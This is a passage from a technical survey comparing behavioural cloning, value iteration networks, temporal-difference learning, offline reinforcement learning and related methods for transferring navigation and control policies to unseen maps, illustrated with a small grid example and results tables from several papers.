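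Hao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment, not on a spatial map. The simulator has 128 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and blood-pressure drugs. The learners had 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. In the table, temperature sets how random the best target policy is, regret is the transfer loss, and value error is a mean squared error.

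| Target temperature | Regret, two-stage | Regret, coupled | Value error, two-stage | Value error, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

Coupling cut the value error by 87–92% but the regret by only 1–4%. The two methods chose almost the same treatments, so the two-stage method's errors were mostly in estimating how good its choices were. Those errors matter to a hospital that wants to predict outcomes, but much less to an agent that only has to act. Coupling's advantage also shrank as the source data grew. There were only 1,024 combinations of state and action, so solving the estimated source equation directly could probably have removed most of the residual, but the experiment did not test this.

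The change of environment was also mild. For any state and action, at most 2.6% of the probability shifted to different next states, and no previously impossible transition became possible. In a second test the maximum was 15.7%, and the results were similar. By comparison, moving a wall shifts 100% of the probability for the actions it affects.

### Building the sweeps into a policy network

Another option is to let a network learn both the reward and the transitions from expert actions, but force it to plan with them. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that a sweep of value iteration has the same form as a layer of a convolutional network. Such a layer computes each cell's new number from a small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere. A value iteration network (VIN) works as follows:

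1. A small network turns a picture of the map into a reward for every cell.
2. A convolution combines these rewards with the current values of neighbouring cells to produce a Q-value for each action in each cell.
3. The largest Q-value in each cell becomes its new value, and the network repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. A final layer converts the Q-values at the agent's position into action probabilities.

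Every step of a value iteration network (VIN) is differentiable, so ordinary behavioural cloning can train the whole network. A VIN trained this way is a policy learned by imitation, but it computes a new plan for each map. Unlike classical IRL, it doesn't require the transition function in advance.

Tamar and colleagues trained VINs on grids with random obstacles and tested them on new grids. They compared the VINs with two networks that have no planning module, a standard convolutional network and a fully convolutional one. The table shows how often each network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

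| Grid size | VIN | Standard convolutional | Fully convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the fully convolutional network predicted the expert's individual moves slightly better than the VIN, with an error of 0.09 against 0.11, but it reached the goal far less often. Low imitation error is evidently a poor guide to whether a policy can complete a route on a new map.

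The VIN's learned reward was strongly negative at obstacles, positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The network's transition weights were the same in every cell and so couldn't represent a blocked move, so it learned to penalise walls instead. Like the wall-pushing reward, this reward contains information about walls, but the network computes it from a picture of the current map. On map B, the penalty would therefore be at e, where the wall now is.

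Learning to plan this way takes many maps. The original VIN used 5,000 for training, according to *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, which found that a VIN trained on 5 to 40 winding mazes did not generalise to new ones. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) reports that planning modules trained by reinforcement learning don't readily extend to larger maps either, even though the same weights should work on a grid of any size. *Generalized Value Iteration Networks* (2017) adapts the design to irregular graphs and real road networks.

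### Thousands of layers for longer routes

Each repetition carries information about the goal only one cell further, as the sweeps on map B did. A route of 1,000 steps therefore needs about 1,000 layers, but adding layers alone makes a VIN fail. *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024) reports that on 15 × 15 mazes, a VIN with 60 layers solved 98% of routes of up to 30 steps, while one with 80 layers solved fewer than 1%.

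In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute the difficulty to a training signal that fades or explodes as it passes back through many layers, and to fixed transition weights that can't describe different mazes. Their network, DT-VIN, computes separate transition weights for each cell from the surrounding patch of the map, so it can represent a wall as a blocked move. In training, it also compares the expert's action with the output of many intermediate layers, but only layers deep enough for information from the goal to have reached the start. Finally, it normalises the transition weights so that they act like probabilities. Without this step, a 600-layer version failed on every task.

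For each maze size, Wang and colleagues trained on 25,000 mazes and tested on 5,000 others. The table gives the percentage each method solved at its best depth.

| Maze size and shortest route | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 × 35, 1–100 steps | 68.4 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| 35 × 35, 200–300 steps | 0 | 0 | 54.4 | 99.8 |
| 100 × 100, 1–600 steps | 45.1 | 75.7 | 69.1 | 100.0 |
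| 100 × 100, 600–1,200 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99.6 |
| 100 × 100, 1,200–1,800 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 88.7 |

GPPN replaces the VIN's repeated layer with a recurrent network that is easier to train. The comparison between the two is strong evidence that a network trained on demonstrations can plan very long routes through unseen mazes. However, the training and test mazes were always the same size, and training requires knowing the length of the shortest route in each example.

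Wang and colleagues found those lengths with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that can already solve all of these mazes. If a full map is available, it is usually simpler to run an ordinary planner and give its directions to the policy, as Jestel and colleagues did. A learned planner is more useful when the agent must work out the map from images. On overhead images of Mars, Tamar and colleagues' VIN found safe routes 84.8% of the time without obstacle labels. A conventional planner did so 90.3% of the time, but it relied on a classifier trained with those labels.

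A network can learn only to predict what each action does and leave the planning to a separate search. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests this on mazes seen from above, with 25 layouts for training and 20 new ones for testing. Its planners did better on the new layouts than policies trained by reinforcement learning to reach arbitrary goals. A version that planned on two time scales gained most on distant goals, though even the hardest were only 13 to 16 grid cells away.

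## Value functions learned to cover unseen states

Value iteration solves every new map from scratch. The other proposal is to learn a value function once, from experience on the training maps, and use its estimates in any state the agent later reaches. A neural network will output a value for a state that no recording contains, just as it will output an action. The proposal works only if that value guides the agent better than the action would.

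### Joining parts of separate recordings

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values from recorded moves, without a transition function. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it updates the estimate for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small step size. The bracketed term is the TD error, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the old estimate. Q-learning updates action values in the same way, using the largest Q-value in s′ as the estimate for the next state. Both methods need rewards, which demonstrations lack, so the designer must supply them or recover them with IRL.

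The update uses the next state's current estimate, regardless of which recording it came from. Suppose we have two recordings from map A. In the first, the agent goes up from a to d, right to e and back left to d, where the recording stops. In the second, it starts at e, goes right to f and down to c, and earns a reward of 1. The table compares Q-learning with a Monte Carlo method, which averages the returns that followed each move.

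| Recorded move | Monte Carlo value | Q-learning value |
|---|---|---|
| up from a | 0 | 0.729 |
| right from d | 0 | 0.81 |
| left from e | 0 | 0.729 |
| right from e | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| down from f | 1 | 1 |

The reward in the second recording raises the values in the first because both recordings pass through e. An agent that takes the best recorded move in each cell walks a–d–e–f–c, a route that neither recording contains.

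At e, a clone goes right or left with equal probability, because each move occurs once in the recordings. It therefore goes back half the time, and its return from a is about 0.61 instead of 0.729. Giving the clone its goal as an input doesn't solve the problem, because goal-conditioned cloning uses only the states reached later in a recording as goals for the earlier moves, and no recording that starts at a reaches c.

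In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) use the term "combinatorial generalisation" for the ability to reach a goal from a start state when the data contains both, but never in the same trajectory. They prove that even unlimited data can lack a trajectory that connects such a pair, so more recordings of the same kind may not help.

Their remedy is to change the goals in the training data. If one recording reaches e and another passes near e on its way to c, the first can also serve as an example of heading for c. In the grid, "up at a, to reach e" would produce the new example "up at a, to reach c". Across ten environments, this improved goal-conditioned and return-conditioned cloning by a factor of up to 2.5. The tests changed only the pairings of start and goal, not the map.

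Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question how much of this ability comes from TD learning. They point out that trajectories almost never cross in realistic tasks, so a network has to generalise between similar states before it can join their segments. Their agents carried boxes to targets on a board without walls.

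In one experiment, agents were trained to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the board, then tested on moving them diagonally. A deep Q-learning agent was almost perfect with one box, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse. With four boxes, the Q-learning agent's success rate fell to 0%. It often dropped a box in the final quarter too early, creating an arrangement it had never seen.

In another test, the agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods also succeeded, and using a larger network helped more than switching to TD learning. Agents can therefore join pieces of experience without TD learning, and TD learning is not always enough for them to do so.

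### The same values on map B

Every Q-value in the table is correct for map A, but each one combines the reward with where the move led on that map. An agent following these values on map B goes up to d and then keeps trying to move right into the wall forever. Its transfer loss is 0.9, the same as the clone's.

The agent could instead keep only the state values and look one step ahead using map B's transition function. At a, it would compare 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for going to d with 0.9 × V(b) for going to b. It would correctly choose b only if the network's estimate of V(b) were above 0.81, and no recording from map A constrains that estimate.

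Suppose the guess for b is 1, perhaps because b is next to the goal. This is correct on map B, but on the third map thin walls make b a dead end. There the agent would enter b and stay, because staying appears to be worth 0.9 and going back only 0.656. A value function that takes only the cell as input can't be right on both maps, so it needs the walls as input too.

An agent that looks further ahead depends less on stored values. With the true reward and two steps of look-ahead on map B, the agent finds that going right twice is worth 0.9, while the best plan through d is worth 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.656, so it reaches c even if V(b) is badly wrong. In general, k steps of look-ahead multiply an error in the stored values by γᵏ, and searching all the way to the goal is the exact replanning described in the previous section.

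Seeing the layout does not guarantee accurate value estimates either. The CoinRun agents that Langosco and colleagues trained saw the whole scene, yet their value estimates stayed high near the end of a level even when the coin was no longer there.

### Practice against copying in unfamiliar buildings

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of trial and error with cloning in new buildings. An agent in the Habitat simulator receives a first-person image and the direction and distance to a goal. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal.

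Song trained a PPO agent and a clone with the same recurrent policy network in four indoor scenes, with 2,000 pairs of start and goal in each. PPO practised on those pairs, while the clone learned from the shortest path for each. The evaluation had three parts:

- 200 of the training pairs from each scene
- 200 new pairs from each training scene
- 994 pairs from 14 scenes that neither agent had seen

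Only the last part tests new layouts.

The study measures success rate and success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed episode has an SPL of 0, and a successful one has an SPL equal to the shortest path length divided by the agent's path length.

On the training pairs, the clone scored about 96% on both success rate and SPL, and beat PPO by 13% in SPL. On new pairs in the same scenes, PPO succeeded 96.75% of the time and beat the clone on both measures. PPO also beat the clone on both measures in the 14 new scenes, but by a smaller margin.

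Song then trained the clone on the shortest paths for another 2,000 pairs in each training scene. Its SPL on unseen tasks rose almost to PPO's level, but its success rate stayed well below PPO's. This is possible because SPL depends on both success rate and path length. For example, if PPO reaches 95 of 100 goals and the shortest paths average 85% of the length of the paths it takes, its SPL is about 0.81. A clone that reaches only 81 goals, but always by the shortest path, has the same SPL.

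Song's explanation is that TD learning lets PPO join fragments of mostly failed attempts, but the experiment doesn't establish this. According to the paper's formula, PPO's updates compare the value estimate with the full discounted return that followed, which is a Monte Carlo target rather than a TD one. PPO also practised recovering from its own mistakes, whereas the clone saw only perfect routes. Comparing PPO with a clone trained on imperfect routes would help to separate these explanations, and Song recommends such data for future clones.

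PPO also had the advantage of being rewarded at each training step for reducing the walking distance to the goal, which was computed from the true map. Without that reward term, it failed completely. It did not need the map during the test, and the policy network chose its actions without using the value function. The study is good evidence that practice on a few layouts produces a policy that transfers better than a clone, but it provides little evidence about whether learned values can be relied on in a new building.

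Training on four scenes instead of one improved both agents in unseen scenes but made both worse in familiar ones, especially the clone. Song suspects that similar goals require different routes in different buildings, which is the same conflict that arises at cell a on maps A and B.

### Learning to search from demonstrations

The SAILOR agent uses its value function at test time. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) starts with a cloned policy for a robot arm and adds three learned parts. A world model predicts what each action will lead to, a reward model scores how much a predicted state resembles the expert's, and a critic estimates the value of what comes after the plan ends.

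At each step, the robot does the following:

1. The cloned policy proposes a short sequence of actions.
2. The search tries many small changes to the sequence inside the world model.
3. It scores each version by its discounted predicted rewards plus γᵏ times the critic's value for the final state, where k is the length of the plan.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best version and plans again.

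SAILOR trains its learned parts on the demonstrations and on the robot's own attempts, including its mistakes, so no person has to label corrections. The critic averages the outputs of two networks drawn from five, then subtracts a penalty that grows as the outputs of all five diverge. SAILOR also periodically trains the cloned policy to copy the results of the search.

On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, SAILOR beat a policy cloned from the same demonstrations at every dataset size tested. Giving the cloned policy 5–10 times as many demonstrations did not close the gap, and its performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations. Jain and colleagues also tested whether a more thorough search would exploit errors in the learned reward. Success did not fall even when the search tried eight times as many plans as in training.

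SAILOR learned to recover from slips, such as a narrowly missed grasp, which put it in new states but in the same layout where it had practised. If a wall moved, the world model would be out of date, like UfO's prediction network, and the critic would still value states for the old layout. The search could correct the critic's errors only within the length of the plan, and only if the world model was accurate.

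### When asking the expert helps

SAILOR practises without the expert, whereas *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can ask the expert for the right action in the states the learner itself reaches. The paper's main result is that such a learner needs only a network that can represent the expert's value function, even if it can't represent the expert's policy.

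Their analysis starts from an identity called the performance difference lemma. With discounting, it is:

expert's return − learner's return = sum over t of γᵗ × [Q(sₜ, expert's action) − Q(sₜ, learner's action)]

Q is the expert's own Q-function, and the states sₜ are the ones the learner visits.

The copied policy on map B can be used to check this. At a, moving up is worth 0.171 less than moving right (0.9 − 0.729). At d, pushing right is worth 0.081 less than moving down (0.81 − 0.729), and the agent repeats this mistake at every later step. The discounted total is 0.171 + 0.081 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 0.9, exactly the transfer loss. Most of the loss comes from d, which the expert would never visit on map B, so recordings of the expert on that map would not reveal the mistake.

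Q is unknown to the learner, so the algorithm, OVI, looks for a policy whose loss in this formula is small for every Q-function its network could represent. If the expert's Q-function is among them, the true loss is small too. OVI fixes the policy for the first time step, then collects expert answers in the states that policy leads to at the second step, and so on.

The number of questions depends on the size of the set of possible Q-functions, not on the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. It also grows with the fifth power of the episode length, and halving the permitted error takes about 16 times as many questions. Viano and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve this from fixed recordings under the same assumption. Some value-based methods can fall short of the expert even with unlimited recordings, because they may appear to match the expert's return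 while visiting different states.

In simulated control tasks, OVI beat cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. These tests also kept the environment fixed. Like DAgger, OVI would need an expert to query on map B.

### One value function for a whole class of problems

Research on automated planning is more ambitious and seeks a single value function for every problem in a class. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023) describes a general value function as one that gives every state of every problem in the class a non-negative number, with 0 only at goals. The number represents cost, so the agent moves to the next state with the lowest number.

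If the agent's chosen move always lowers the value assigned to its state, the agent can never return to an earlier state. Since there are finitely many states, it must reach the goal. This holds for every problem in the class, including unseen ones. The values don't have to be exact distances to the goal.

A simple candidate value function counts the moves to c as if there were no walls. It gives 2 at a, 1 at b and f, 3 at d and 2 at e. On map B, the value falls from 2 to 1 to 0 as the agent moves, and the agent succeeds. On map A, the only way forward from a is up to d, which raises the value from 2 to 3, so the guarantee fails. Counting moves around the actual walls works on both maps, giving 4–3–2–1–0 on map A and 2–1–0 on map B, but it requires knowing where the walls are.

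Earlier work by the same researchers trained graph neural networks to do this. Such a network takes objects and the relations between them as input, so it can process problems with any number of objects. They first trained it on the true distances. A later version needed no distances and instead minimised the error in the Bellman equation,

| V(s) − (1 + the lowest V(s′) among the next states) |

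on small problems. The agent still has to know where each move leads in the new problem, but it only looks one step ahead.

The 2023 paper instead trains a policy and a value function together and applies only the policy to new problems. The policies generalised almost as well as those from combinatorial planning methods, which can be proved correct but scale poorly. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to relations that graph networks can't express and to the demand for shortest solutions. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, a general policy can solve every problem, but finding the shortest solution is intractable.

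They also note that it is often easier to represent a policy with features than a value function, though Viano and colleagues give cases where the reverse is true. Neither result shows which transfers more easily to a new map.

### Successor features

A value function learned for one goal is of little use for another. Successor features solve this by separating what the agent will encounter from how much each thing is worth. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w, then

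Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

where ψ(s, a), the successor features, is the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in s and following a given policy.

The features here are "enters d", "enters e" and so on. For the expert's walk on map A, the successor features at a are 1 for d, 0.9 for e, 0.81 for f and 0.729 for c. With a weight of 1 on c, the walk has a value of 0.729. If the reward moves to f, the value becomes 0.81 without further learning. An agent that stores successor features for several policies can compare them under the new weights and take the action with the highest value under any of those policies. Bortkiewicz and colleagues credit this method to Barreto and colleagues and describe it as transfer across mixtures of rewards.

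The separation is attractive for IRL because the recordings only have to determine w. But ψ depends on the transitions, so on map B the stored numbers still predict that going up from a leads to e and eventually to c. The correct figures for the best route there are 1 for b and 0.9 for c. Successor features therefore help when the goal changes and the map does not, which is the opposite of the problem here.

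*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that measures the distance between states using predicted future visits. It first trains a network on random movements to predict which states an agent will visit on its way to various goals. Two states count as close if the network represents them similarly. Straight-line distance can be misleading when an agent is near an expert's state but can't reach it from there.

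With this measure, agents reached expert-level performance on simulated robots from a single demonstration that recorded only states. The network learned where the obstacles were from random movements in the test environment, so moving a wall would make its distances wrong.

### Untried actions look too good

Unlike cloning, learning values from fixed recordings is prone to overestimating actions that nobody took. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the data doesn't show the consequences of those actions, and the learner can't try them to find out. A network still assigns them values, and Q-learning uses the largest value in the next state, so it tends to pick overestimates and carry them into its other estimates.

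On map A, no recording shows the agent pushing right at f. Suppose the network estimates the value of this action as 2, although its true value is 0.9. Q-learning then raises the value of e to 1.8, d to 1.62 and a to 1.458, twice the correct figures. The agent walks to f and pushes against the edge forever. If it could practise, it would receive 0 for the push and stay at f. With full updates, seven tries would bring the estimate below 1, and the agent would then step down to c.

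Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings, has several defences. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the values of unrecorded actions low. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns only from actions in the data, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the agent to actions like the recorded ones. All three make the agent cautious about the unfamiliar, which can keep it out of b on map B, just as low rewards for unvisited cells would.

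### Cloning ahead on unseen levels

Mediratta and colleagues tested whether offline reinforcement learning generalises to new levels. They used the 16 Procgen video games, in which a program generates levels with different layouts. They trained the agents on recordings of 200 levels, tuned them on 50 more, and tested them on 100 others. The recordings came from a trained PPO agent, except in the mixed datasets, where half came from an earlier version of that agent that scored half as well.

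| Recordings | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 200 levels | New levels | Cloning clearly ahead of BCQ, CQL and IQL |
| Mixed, 200 levels | New levels | Cloning still ahead |
| Expert, one level | Same level | Cloning best |
| Mixed, one level | Same level | Offline RL equal or better in most games |

The second row is surprising because offline reinforcement learning is meant to learn from imperfect data. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) found that it can clearly beat cloning when rewards are sparse or the data is noisy, especially in long tasks. The single-level results agree with that finding, but with many levels, cloning did better than offline reinforcement learning.

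Cloning also beat Decision Transformer, which imitates recorded actions given the return the agent should achieve. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, cloning beat CQL and BCQ on new shopping instructions. Recordings from more levels improved every method's results on new levels, while more recordings from the same levels helped little. Every offline method did worse than PPO, which learned by acting in the environment.

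These results count against relying on values learned from recordings, but they don't show that values transfer worse than actions. Cloning was also ahead on the training levels, and with mixed data the drop from training to test levels was similar for all methods. Much of offline reinforcement learning's deficit therefore arose while it was learning 200 levels at once, which IQL in particular had trouble fitting.

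### Replies to the offline results

Later work has examined different possible causes. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) varied the amounts of data used to train the value function and the policy in eight environments. The values were often good enough, but the policy made poor use of them.

A common way to train a policy is to copy the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. Park and colleagues compared this with a method that moves the policy towards high-value actions while keeping it near the recorded ones. The second method did as well or better in 15 of 16 settings. On one dataset from a simulated running robot, it scored 131, compared with 78 for the first method, when both learned values in the same way.

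The other main weakness was the policy's poor accuracy in states it encountered only during testing. Using the value function to adjust the policy during testing improved performance. This supports using learned values in unfamiliar states, but the test environments were the same as those used in training.

Another approach lets the agent try untried actions in a learned model. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trains a world model on recordings from many Procgen levels, then lets an agent practise inside it. Each imagined episode starts from a recorded state and runs for a random length. Half the time, the method returns to starting states where the agent recently did better than its value function predicted, because there is more to learn there.

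In seven Procgen games, the resulting agents did considerably better on held-out levels than the cloning and offline reinforcement learning baselines. This result is the strongest reply, since the layouts were new and all the training data came from recordings. However, the value function guided training, and the agents used only the policy to play the new levels. As in Song's study, the benefit came from practice rather than from consulting stored values on a new map.

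In *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues (2024) accept that classical offline methods fail in unseen environments. They propose alternatives and prove that these find near-optimal policies in such environments.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that pessimism about untried actions is harmless if it follows the symmetries of the task. Suppose rotating a scene doesn't change the best action. If the recordings show a good move in one scene but not in its rotated copy, a pessimistic learner lowers the move's value only in the copy. The network then learns a difference in value that doesn't exist and applies it to new scenes.

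A proof for very wide networks shows that symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming performance in new scenes, as long as the best actions keep a large enough lead over the others. Milder pessimism that breaks the symmetry can guarantee failure. In a test, a two-jointed arm had its shoulder at one of four points on a circle during training and anywhere on the circle afterwards. The arm's performance stayed close to optimal with symmetric values, even when the pessimism was about ten times the largest possible return, but more pessimism made it worse when the values were asymmetric.

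The recommended approach for real recordings is to penalise the policy when its output changes between rotated copies of the same state. With IQL and CQL, this worked better than adding rotated copies to the training data. However, the designer must know the symmetry, and rearranged walls seldom follow one. For example, flipping map A top to bottom moves its wall from the lower row to the upper row, as on map B, but also moves the start and the goal.
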